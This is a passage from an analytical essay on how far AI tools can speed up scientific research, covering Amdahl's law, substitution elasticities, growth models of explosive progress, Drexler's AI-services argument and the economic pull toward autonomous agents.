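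This bias could be large enough to explain the whole result. If the standard deviation of scientists' output is 1.4 times the average, which is plausible because a few people publish a great deal, the bias alone would give users about three times as many papers as non-users. Comparing papers per year removes the part of the bias that comes from long careers, but not the part that comes from publishing quickly. Hao and colleagues still found a gap between scientists with similar early careers, which they take as evidence that AI itself contributes. But papers written later in a career also affect who counts as a user, so this comparison may not remove the bias. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation and that they miss any use of AI not mentioned in a paper's title or abstract.

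The data on team size suggest a more modest gain. AI papers averaged 5.57 authors, and other papers averaged 6.90. If the papers were otherwise comparable and each author spent the same amount of time on them, AI teams produced 1.24 times as many papers per person. Those are big assumptions. For example, a computational project may need fewer people than a laboratory experiment even without AI.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects are close together. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which may mean that AI research produces many separate follow-ups instead of a connected line of work. AI papers were concentrated in areas with plenty of data.

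The study's summary is too strong in saying that adopting AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study. The 4.63% is a difference between AI papers and other papers, and AI papers were under 1% of the total, so they can hardly have narrowed science as a whole by much. Some of the difference may also come from vocabulary, because AI papers in unrelated fields share terms like "neural network". The concern will be more serious if most research comes to use AI and scientists neglect questions with little data.

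### The materials laboratory study

The ideal study would give AI to a random selection of scientists and measure what they discovered. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper that seemed to report such a study. It described a company that introduced an AI tool for designing materials to 1,018 researchers in random order. With the tool, researchers supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and developed 17% more product prototypes.

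The response was enthusiastic. According to The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by someone with a background in materials science, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Atlantic* and *Nature* covered the paper. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, called it "fantastic", and his colleague David Autor said he was "floored". The Decoder, a technology news site that had also covered the paper, later reported that MIT was disowning it.

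MIT declared in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor, who had raised concerns with MIT, said nobody should rely on the paper's findings in academic or public discussion. They noted that the paper was already widely discussed in the literature on AI and science, although no journal had published it. MIT did not disclose what its confidential review had found. The blogger at The BS Detector thinks the data were invented, but this is an inference.

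The blogger also lists warning signs that readers could have noticed earlier. Few companies employ over a thousand people to discover materials, and it would be odd for one of them to run such an experiment and then give the results to a first-year student. Nearly every test in the paper gave a clear result. The paper used a single scale to measure how new metals, polymers and other substances were, though their structures differ too much for a simple comparison. A materials scientist might have objected to this quickly, but most people discussing the paper were economists.

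The paper's claimed gains shrink from materials to patents to prototypes, as one would expect if the later steps were bottlenecks. But if the data can't be trusted, this pattern can't be either, so the paper shouldn't be cited even as an illustration. It drew attention partly because there was little other evidence. Hardly anyone had randomised access to a research tool and followed the results as far as new products.

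### Twice as many papers

Many researchers post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before a journal has reviewed them. The archive received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and by 40% a year over the next two.

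The number of scientific papers has grown quickly, but it is not a good measure of progress. From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, as a stopgap while its staff worked out how to respond to papers written with AI. 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, writes that arXiv complained of "thin papers", which contain little, and "salami papers", which split one study into several papers. Submissions to arXiv's AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years, while submissions to other categories had roughly doubled. Total submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

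Some of the growth may well be real. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, argues that a scientist with AI tools and automated equipment can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months. In her view, arXiv is limiting the amount of science that enters the record to what its volunteer moderators have time to read. The recent results in mathematics make her argument hard to dismiss.

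The number of submissions can't show how much of the growth is real. If a laboratory that used to publish one full study a year now publishes three papers, it may have split the same amount of work into three, or AI may have let it complete three full studies. Someone has to read and judge the papers to find out, which takes far longer than counting them. The cap has made the count even harder to interpret, because the new rule could slow submissions after October 2026 even if research kept speeding up.

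## How much does speeding up one step speed up the whole of research?

In chip design, crystallography, protein science and drug discovery, software made single steps tens or thousands of times faster, but each field as a whole sped up far less. Much of the difference follows arithmetically from the share of the work the tool covers. The rest depends on whether researchers can replace slower steps by doing more of the faster one.

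### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes one year, and a fraction f of that year goes into a step that a tool makes k times faster. The other steps still take 1 − f of a year, and the faster step now takes f/k. The speed-up of the whole project is therefore

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument about computers with many processors in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967). According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he put the share of instructions that had to run one after another at about 40%, which would limit the speed-up to a factor of 2.5. He thought programmers might halve that share, which would raise the limit to 5, but probably couldn't cut it to a third of its size, which would raise the limit to 7.5. He concluded that the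 maximum would be between five and seven.

| Share of time the tool covers (f) | Whole project, step 10 times faster | Whole project, step instant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 100 |

Once a tool is much faster than the old method, extending it to more of the work helps more than making it faster still. If a tool covers 30% of the work at ten times the old speed, making it infinitely fast raises the overall speed-up only from 1.37 to 1.43. Extending it to 50% of the work at the original tenfold speed raises the overall speed-up to 1.82. More speed is very valuable only when the tool covers nearly everything, as in the last row.

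The value of f for a field should account for time spent on projects that fail. In the invented crystallography laboratory, calculating took 40 of the 240 days needed for a structure, or a sixth. But if only one project in five gets past the 90 days of growing crystals, each finished structure takes 450 days of growing and 150 days of other work, including the 40 days of calculating. Calculating is then only 7% of the total, and making it instant would speed up the laboratory by a factor of 1.07 instead of 1.2.

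### When one task can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of every step. Research is usually more flexible. For example, extra calculation can sometimes make up for a poorer crystal.

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If calculation becomes four times cheaper relative to crystal growing, a laboratory with σ = 0 will do the same amount of calculation per crystal as before, one with σ = 0.5 will do twice as much, and one with σ = 2 will do 16 times as much.

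A constant-elasticity production function assumes that σ is the same at all prices. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the amounts of each task and a₁, a₂ and so on are their weights, research output is

R = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Now suppose a tool makes one step k times cheaper, and that step used to take a share f of the budget. If the laboratory divides its budget again to get as much output as possible, its output rises by a factor of

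S = ((1 − f) + f·k^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

With σ = 0, this is Amdahl's law. For another case below one, take σ = 0.5, f = 1/3 and k = 100. Then k^(σ−1) is 1/10, the sum in the brackets is 2/3 + 1/30 = 0.7, and output rises by a factor of 1/0.7², or 2.04. With σ = 2, the sum is 2/3 + 100/3 = 34, and output rises 34-fold. The table shows how much σ matters for a step that takes a third of the budget. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes S = k^f.)

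| σ | Step 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.68 | 2.04 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 4.64 | no limit |
| 2 | 4 | 34 | no limit |

When σ is below one, the laboratory does more of the cheap step but spends a smaller share of its budget on it. In the example, the share falls from 33% to 5% when σ is 0.5. When σ is 2, researchers find so many uses for the cheap step that its share rises to 98%.

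Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call tasks with an elasticity below one "weak links". Even with an infinite amount of every task but one, output is limited by how much of the remaining task people can do. Unless σ is zero, progress on any task helps while the tasks are roughly in balance, and the weakest task becomes the main limit only once the others are abundant.

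### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol noticed a similar problem in whole economies in the 1960s. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates it with an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but construction doesn't improve, the economy may only double in size, because a think-piece is a poor substitute for a building. In real economies, televisions and food became cheap, while healthcare and education took a growing share of spending.

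It is called a cost disease because the slow sector also becomes more expensive. Workers there could take jobs in the sectors that improved, so employers have to raise their pay even if they produce no more than before. Suppose a research project costs $50,000 for computing and $50,000 for laboratory work. If computing becomes 100 times cheaper and technicians' pay rises by 20%, the project costs $60,500, 99% of it for laboratory work. A dollar then buys 1.65 times as much research as before, compared with 1.98 times if pay hadn't risen.

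The growing share of chip engineers who check designs looks like the same effect within research. Data on computers across the whole economy also provide some evidence of it. Jones and Tonetti report that computers earned about 4.3% of income in American private business around 2000 and 3.0% recently, although computing power had grown enormously. With σ above one, cheaper computing should have raised that share. But these figures cover every use of computers, and research could be different.

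### Jones's model of AI in research

Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*) applies this formula to AI. In his model, people can do every research task and machines can do some of them. A laboratory uses machines for the tasks they can do more cheaply than people, and divides a fixed budget among all the tasks to make as much progress as possible. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones writes θ for ρ, so the strength of the bottlenecks is given by σ = 1/(1 − θ), and a lower θ means stronger bottlenecks.

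Jones's main examples use σ = 0.5, roughly the median that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated in 2019 across hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That study looked at differences in the people on a project, not the machines, so Jones is assuming that its result also applies to AI. He also assumes that a third of research spending goes to machines, materials and buildings, because about two thirds goes to pay.

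If everything in the non-labour third of spending became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast. But AI can't replace a microscope or a particle accelerator. If it covers only half of the non-labour tasks, or a sixth of all spending, research could go at most 1.44 times as fast. Calculation makes up the same share of spending in the crystallography laboratory before failed projects are counted, so the laboratory's maximum speedup is 1.2 times with a fixed recipe and 1.44 times with σ = 0.5.

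Research can speed up much more if machines also take over work that people do now. With infinitely productive machines, automating 25% of the current human tasks raises the limit on acceleration to 4 times, and automating 90% raises it to 225 times. A tenfold acceleration requires automating about half of the human tasks, however good the machines are. If machines start with half of all research tasks and then take over 60% of the human ones, they must become about 100 times as productive to speed up research tenfold. If they take over 80%, they need to become only ten times as productive.

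These numbers are sensitive to σ. With a fixed recipe, the limits of 4 and 225 fall to 2 and 15. (Jones himself associates Amdahl's law with σ = 0.5, because there he averages the speeds of the steps without moving resources between them. Once the laboratory can move its budget, the law corresponds to σ = 0.)

Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern in American private business. They estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks, the sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they assume σ = 0.3, which already makes coverage important, and because they relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate when machines took over each task.

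### How researchers respond to a cheaper step

Amdahl's law compares two ways of doing the same project, but researchers often change the project when one step becomes cheap.

Many teams attempt harder problems, as chip designers did, which lowers the gain measured by counting finished results. Suppose half of a team's time goes into a step that becomes ten times faster. The team could do its old projects 1.82 times as fast. If it instead spends as long as before on every step, it does ten times as much of the fast step, and each project contains 5.5 times as much work, measured at the old speeds. The team presumably values one larger project more than 1.82 of the old ones, since it chose the larger project, but it finishes no more projects than before.

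Researchers also run many more trials. SHELXD sometimes makes more than a million attempts at solving one crystal structure, and drug companies screen huge numbers of compounds. This raises the gain above what Amdahl's law predicts, since a project may take as long as before but end with a better result. But the result improves far less than the number of trials grows. If candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above it. If the scores have a correlation of 0.4 with results in patients, running a thousand times as many trials raises the top scorer's expected clinical result from 0.6 to 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

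Reorganising the work around the faster step also raises the gain, usually after a delay. For example, more crystallographers started from a predicted model once AlphaFold's predictions were free. In effect, reorganising raises σ. A study of the first year or two after a tool appears may therefore underestimate the tool's eventual effect.

Amdahl's law fails when researchers use a tool to do something that was impossible before. No mathematician spent any time checking 10^112 colourings by hand, so f was zero, and the law predicts no gain from the SAT solver that settled the five-colour Schur problem. If we count new theorems instead, the result is included and the measured gain is larger. But valuing the result by how much work it would have taken by hand would exaggerate the gain, as with the organiser chip.

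### Could a tool remove the bottleneck?

All of these formulas assume a fixed list of necessary tasks. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects to this assumption in Jones and Tonetti's model and expects AI to be general enough to overcome more of the weak links. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously people take such bottlenecks.

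Jones and Tonetti already allow for part of the objection. Their model fixes the tasks but lets the ways of doing them change. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. Similarly, a biologist's task may be to learn a protein's shape, and growing a crystal is one way to do it. AlphaFold removed that bottleneck for biologists who need the rough shape of a single chain, but those who need to see how an untested drug changes the protein often still need an experiment.

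A tool is more likely to remove a bottleneck if the slow step can be done on a computer. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, contrasts drugs and chips, which need physical tests, with software, where AI can move between idea and test thousands of times. Chips are an intermediate case, because engineers do most of their checking by simulation, but the low share of chips that work on the first attempt suggests that simulation still misses many faults. In mathematics, nearly everything except human understanding can be done on a computer, and general models have removed the bottleneck of finding proofs for some problems.

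Some bottlenecks are matters of judgement. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A tool that could make such decisions across a whole project would hardly count as narrow.

Amdahl's law suggests a way to detect a removed bottleneck. If a tool only speeds up one step, it can't save more time than that step used to take. In the crystallography laboratory, faster calculation alone can't bring a project below 200 days. If projects fell to 155 days after the program arrived, something must have shortened the other steps too.

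To apply this test, researchers need the start and end dates of each step before and after the tool arrived, for failed as well as successful projects. Comparing laboratories that adopted the tool at different times would help rule out other causes. The Seattle structural genomics centre's records are a good start because they show how many proteins reached each stage. If the share of purified proteins that crystallised had jumped soon after a new program arrived, the program might have relieved the main bottleneck. But the published counts don't show how long each stage took.

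### How well can research tasks replace one another?

Most of the recent estimates concern AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how research computing per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to pay. They found σ = 2.58, which means computing and researchers replace each other easily.

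They then repeated the calculation, replacing the raw amount of computing with the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. Computing had become cheaper, but these experiments had become more expensive because the models had grown so much. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the inputs must be used in fixed proportions.

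The data had only 27 observations, and nobody outside the companies knew how much computing went to research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites another estimate for OpenAI that year, that 90% of its research and development computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The definitions may differ, but the gap is large enough to be worrying. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias Whitfill and Wu's first estimate if the true ratio stayed constant. Their second estimate is more fragile, because assuming a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

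*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses σ = 0.61 for AI research tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The central value comes from an economic model by the research group Epoch AI, not from observing researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes σ = 1 and gives cognitive work a weight of 0.7, because pay is about 70% of research spending.

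| Source | What replaces what | σ | Limit if a third of spending became free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, large experiments | Experiments and researchers | about 0 | 1.5 |
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks in the economy | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Benjamin Jones | Research tasks | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Tadepalli | AI research tasks | 0.61 (0 to 0.83) | 2.8 (1.5 to 10.9) |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Cognitive work and other inputs | 1 | no limit |
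| Whitfill and Wu, raw computing | Computing and researchers | 2.58 | no limit |

We can't settle the matter from the 70% share of pay, because that share is compatible with any value of σ, and the result depends heavily on σ. If cognitive work rises 100-fold while equipment and materials stay the same, research effort rises 25-fold with σ = 1 and only 3.3-fold with σ = 0.5.

Even an accurate estimate of σ from today's data might miss a future bottleneck. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* makes this point about remote and in-person work in the economy. The same could happen in a laboratory where 98% of the work is easy to replace and the other 2% is getting a committee to approve experiments. Replacement would look easy in almost any data the laboratory has now, but if each project still needs the same amount of the committee's time, the laboratory can never work more than 50 times as fast.

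Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and computing for experiments. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Asking about a doubling would probably not work well. If researchers and computing matter equally, doubling one of them raises output by a factor of 1.33 when σ is 0.5 and 1.46 when σ is 2, and few managers could guess accurately enough to distinguish these. A tenfold increase gives factors of 1.8 and 4.3, which are much easier to tell apart, but few managers have seen one input grow that much while the other stayed fixed.

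## Could narrow tools alone make research accelerate explosively?

Research keeps accelerating only if each advance adds enough to the effort behind the next one to make up for ideas getting harder to find. A tool that makes research twice as fast doesn't meet this condition by itself. A set of separate narrow tools could in principle, but they would have to cover nearly all of the work, including building new tools, and it is doubtful whether such a collection would still be narrow.

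### One tool gives a temporary burst

Economists often describe the growth of ideas with this equation:

growth rate of A = c · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is effective research effort, and c is a constant. Effective effort includes the help researchers get from tools, so ten people whose software doubles their output count as twenty. The exponent λ is below one if researchers get in each other's way, for instance by duplicating work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

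Suppose a field has λ = 1 and β = 0.5, and its number of researchers grows by 10% a year. Technology then improves by 20% a year, because at that rate the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty (10% = 0.5 × 20%). All growth rates here compound continuously.

Now a new tool doubles everyone's effective effort. Growth jumps to 40% a year, but the field also uses up its easier ideas faster, so growth falls to 24.5% after ten years and 21.5% after twenty, and eventually returns to its original 20%. The gain is still large, because technology ends up four times as advanced as it would have been without the tool.

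Aghion, Jones and Jones reach the same conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, using a model in which people and machines divide up the research tasks. If machines take over one batch of tasks and then no more, technology reaches a higher level but its long-run growth rate stays the same. This holds as long as tasks are poor substitutes for one another and ideas get harder to find.

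A steady stream of new tools does more. Suppose machines take over 5% of the remaining human tasks every year, so the same researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5, this adds 10 percentage points to the annual growth of effective effort, and the invented field's growth rate settles at 40% instead of 20%. The rate stays at 40% as long as new tools keep arriving at this pace, but it doesn't rise further. To reach ten times the original rate, machines would have to take over 45% of the remaining human tasks every year.

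### What an explosion requires

Growth can explode only if better technology raises effective effort. Suppose the number of researchers is fixed and S is proportional to A^γ, so that a 1% improvement in technology raises effective effort by γ%. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λγ − β), so growth speeds up as technology improves if λγ is greater than β and slows down if λγ is smaller.

The table shows how long each doubling of technology takes in the invented field, starting from growth of 20% a year.

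| γ | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.7 years | 4.3 | 6.5 | 12.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 years | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.2 years | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

With γ = 0.7, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 25 years. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type II" explosion, and use "Type I" for growth that rises without limit but is finite at every date. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate at some point, though a field could still speed up enormously before then.

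The ratio λγ/β is the loop gain from the discussion of chip design, and growth is again explosive if it exceeds one. Rough evidence from Moore's law suggests that the ratio was below one for chips. Each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before, which puts λγ about 0.19 below β if λ is 1.

### A few tasks that only people can do

With narrow tools, γ doesn't stay the same. Suppose machines can do 90% of the invented field's work, measured by cost, and only people can do the other 10%. The machines start out exactly as productive as people and then improve in step with the field's technology, while the number of people stays fixed. If σ is 0.5 and A starts at 1, the last section's formula gives

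S = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/√A)²

By the time technology has improved 81-fold, effective effort has risen 25-fold and ideas are nine times as hard to find (the square root of 81). Growth peaks at this point at 25/9, or 2.8, times its original rate, having risen from 20% to 56% a year in about 12 years. Fourteen years later, technology is 10,000 times its original level, effort is 84 times its original level, and ideas are 100 times as hard to find, so growth has fallen below 17% a year. Effort can never rise more than 100-fold, however good the machines get, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

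The explosion ends because the machines become cheap. In this model, γ equals the share of the research budget that goes to machines. That share starts at 90% but falls as the human tasks come to dominate costs, and growth stops accelerating once the machines' share drops below half.

| Share of work only people can do | Highest growth rate | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 1 |
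| 10% | 56% | 2.8 times |
| 5% | 105% | 5.3 times |
| 2.5% | 205% | 10 times |
| 1% | 505% | 25 times |
| None | no limit | no limit |

A fixed share of human-only tasks therefore rules out growth that accelerates forever, but it allows explosive growth in the weaker sense of many times the historical rate. The tools would have to cover about 97.5% of the work to reach ten times that rate. With a fixed recipe (σ = 0), growth would be limited to five times its starting rate even if only 1% of the work were human-only.

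If σ is exactly one, the machines' share of the budget never falls. Growth in the invented field then explodes as soon as tools cover more than half of the work, which a collection of narrow tools might manage. Aghion and colleagues find something similar for a whole economy, where better technology also pays for more machines. If machines do half of the tasks in both production and research, and β is 0.5, growth explodes provided that a 1% improvement in technology directly raises output by more than 0.5%. (One step in their original proof was wrong, but Philip Trammell has since supplied a correct one.)

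If σ is above one, growth explodes under fairly general conditions even if machines never take over another task, because society can build more of the machines it already has. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason to treat σ below one as the natural case. People have been accumulating machines for more than two centuries without setting off an explosion, which is decent evidence that researchers still can't do without the tasks machines are bad at.

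A step that machines can do but can't improve limits acceleration much as a human step does. Aghion and colleagues note that the fastest computer of 2016 did over a hundred billion times as many operations per second as Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of 1943, yet economic growth did not accelerate. Power plants became only modestly more efficient over that time, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much more efficient they can become.

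### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, compares two extreme futures. In "Tool World", AI helps people but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI can do any job by itself, and people can run as many copies as their computers allow. Sytsma simulated both from 2025 to 2045, using 1,000 random draws of the uncertain quantities.

| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year |
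|---|---|---|
| No new AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Tools add about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, and the economy grows an average of 3.8 percentage points faster with agents than with tools. By 2045, Agent World's economy is about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's. Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of the simulations, where agents were inefficient and had too little computing power.

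Most of this difference follows from the assumptions. In Tool World, AI multiplies each human researcher's output by a factor between 1.1 and 1.9 that stays constant for all 20 years. This matches the case of the single tool at the start of this section, which can only give a temporary burst. Long-run growth then depends on the number of human researchers, which depends on population. Sytsma calls Agent World's lead "unsurprising" because the model defines Tool World as limited by human population growth.

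Real tools improve over time, so the factor could grow. If it doubled every decade, it would add about 7% a year to effective research effort, roughly three times the growth in human researchers that Sytsma assumes. Research still wouldn't have to accelerate explosively, but it would come closer to doing so.

In Agent World, by contrast, the number of agents grows with the stock of computers, which grows with the economy, so effective effort rises with technology. Agents can also replace people perfectly, so no task requires a human. The two worlds therefore differ in whether the AI keeps improving or multiplying, and in whether it covers every task. A large collection of narrow tools that kept improving and covered 98% of research would fit neither world.

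Sytsma also finds that agents have little effect on growth when they make up less than a quarter of all researchers, and an enormous one above 90%. The report is inconsistent about the size of that effect, putting the lead over Tool World in 2045 at more than 15 percentage points in one place and more than 30 in another. The growth may come from the number of agents rather than their share, because they reach 90% of the research workforce only in simulations with a huge number of them. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that coverage has to be nearly complete.

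### Many services that build more services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made the best-known argument that explosive progress doesn't need a single general AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from how people already develop AI. They decide what a system should do, design, test and deploy it, and use feedback to improve it. He argues that software can take over each of these tasks, and that each task it takes over makes it easier to develop software for the others. His slides from the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), describe research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate".

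At the end of this process, AI services would cover every task, including developing new services. No program would have to rewrite itself. For example, one system might develop a better translation program, which would only translate, even if it contained a lot of knowledge about chemistry and law. Drexler thinks a single self-improving agent would be harder to build and would offer little that the services didn't.

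The growth equation supports Drexler on this point because it doesn't require one program to do several tasks. If every task has a program and all the programs improve with technology, γ can stay high even though each program does only one task.

It is unclear whether tools will ever cover every task. Drexler deliberately assumes nothing about the pace or order of automation, so we can't infer from his argument when the last human tasks would disappear. So far, tools have handled some steps extremely well for decades while people kept doing others, such as deciding what a chip should do.

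The list of tasks also changes as research advances. Suppose new tasks replace 5% of a field's tasks each year, and people need a year to build a tool for each new one. About 5% of the tasks then have no tool at any given time. If research and the turnover of tasks both speed up tenfold but tools still take a year to build, that share rises to 39%. Acceleration would therefore increase the share of work left to people, unless tool-building sped up just as much. Drexler's argument therefore depends on the service of developing new services.

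It is also the least narrow part. Drexler intends the "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services to be equivalent to the "general" in artificial general intelligence, and he allows some of the services to be broad. He argues that general ability can be spread over many programs, not that it is unnecessary.

Companies have since trained general language models first and then adapted them to particular jobs, rather than building up general ability from specialised parts. This doesn't refute Drexler, since people still use the models mostly as services, but it means general systems arrived before narrow tools had covered most of research.

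### Feedback between fields

Several fields might speed each other up even if none of them could accelerate explosively alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Better chips, for example, let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. Research also raises economic output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

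Suppose, for example, that a 1% improvement in either software or chips leads to a further 0.6% improvement in the same field and 0.5% in the other. Either field alone has a loop gain of 0.6, so its progress would fade out. But if both improve by 1%, each then gains another 1.1%, and the improvements keep growing.

This is probably the best reason to take a narrow explosion seriously, because it means that we could miss such an explosion by studying one field at a time. The chip industry's record doesn't rule one out either. Its engineers had better and better software, but people wrote nearly all of it, so the loop through software research was weak.

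In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the research in other fields. Narrow tools could plausibly automate the 5%. Fully automating software research is much harder, because it includes deciding which experiments to run and working out why they failed. The six-year figure follows from the assumptions of a simple model and isn't a forecast.

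Davidson and colleagues add that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if machines take over tasks fast enough. This is consistent with the calculation for human-only tasks, where growth peaked because the human share of the work was fixed. If that share keeps shrinking quickly, the peak keeps moving further away.

Forethought, a research organisation, has given rough odds that each loop alone could keep AI progress accelerating once AI research is automated: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgements that draw on mathematical work by two of Davidson's co-authors, so they aren't independent support. They also assume that AI already does the research, so they don't address whether narrow tools could automate it.

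### Do tools turn into agents?

A tool gives its user a result and waits, while an agent decides what to do next and does it. Whether a system is an agent is separate from how narrow it is. AlphaGo, for example, chose its own moves but could only play Go. Sytsma's two worlds combine the two distinctions, since the tools are narrow and the agents can do everything.

The independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that tools won't remain tools. In Sytsma's summary of the argument, agents inherently outperform tools at many tasks and so are more economically efficient. For example, suppose a chip design program needs ten minutes to propose and test a change to a circuit. If an engineer has to approve each change and checks once an hour, the program gets through eight changes in a working day, compared with 144 in 24 hours if it can approve its own changes and run all night. A company that insisted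 on the engineer's approval would fall behind one that didn't.

The pressure to remove people is much weaker where the other steps are slow or mistakes are expensive. A crystallographer who waits 90 days for a crystal gains almost nothing when a program cuts a decision from an hour to a second. A company about to pay for a new round of chip manufacturing has good reason to have a person check the design first. The pressure is strong in AI research because many of its experiments are quick and run entirely on computers.

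Drexler and Branwen disagree less than it may seem. Drexler expects many of the services to be agents with limited jobs, and doubts only that anyone needs a general agent that rewrites itself. Turning a tool into an agent helps explosive growth by removing the human approvals between its steps, but it doesn't give the tool new abilities. For example, a circuit-design program that approves its own changes still can't decide whether the company should be making a different chip.

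### What would join the tools together?

Even in a laboratory with an excellent narrow tool for every step, from cloning a gene to writing up the structure, someone still has to move results between steps, work out why a step failed, and choose the next protein. If this work takes 5% of the original effort and tools can't help with it, the earlier table shows that growth is limited to about five times its starting rate.

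Moving results between steps is the easiest part to automate. SHELXT already turns a set of measurements into a refined crystal structure without stopping, and chip designers routinely run synthesis, placement and routing in sequence. These fixed sequences are still narrow because they can only do the job their programmers built them for, and they tend to break when a result is unusual. Even agents built on general models often failed at the links between stages when they attempted whole chip designs.

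Interpreting failures is harder because the cause often lies outside the tool's task. When a program can't solve a crystal structure, the crystal may be damaged, the protein may be impure, or a detector setting may be wrong, as with the electron measurements that the newer SHELXT couldn't solve. Programmers can add checks for every failure they know about, but new methods fail in ways they haven't seen before, and most methods would be new in a field that was accelerating explosively.

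A narrow program can choose problems if someone has given it a score to maximise. For instance, it could list the human proteins for which AlphaFold's predictions are least confident and work through them in order. But it couldn't judge whether biologists need better microscopes more than another hundred protein structures, because comparing the uses of each takes knowledge of many fields.

Whether a collection of narrow programs is narrow or general depends on how it handles a task that nobody built it for. If it can't do the task, people have to extend it, so they remain a bottleneck. If the collection can find or build a suitable tool, combine it with the others and notice when the tool fails, it can take on many different research tasks. That makes it a general system, regardless of how many programs it contains.

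A collection of only narrow tools could still make research accelerate explosively in a field where the tasks never change, machines can do all of them, and each result makes the next one easier to find. The search for faster algorithms for one fixed problem may come close to meeting these conditions, since a computer can both propose and test the candidates. But such a field may soon run out of improvements. Aghion and colleagues argue that AI may solve a problem with the researchers, but it would not change what there is to discover.

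Probably nobody will test how far narrow tools alone could speed up research. AlphaEvolve and the new chip-design agents already rely on general language models for work that narrow tools don't cover, because that is easier than writing a separate program for each task. As narrow tools cover more of research, developers will probably use general models for the rest.

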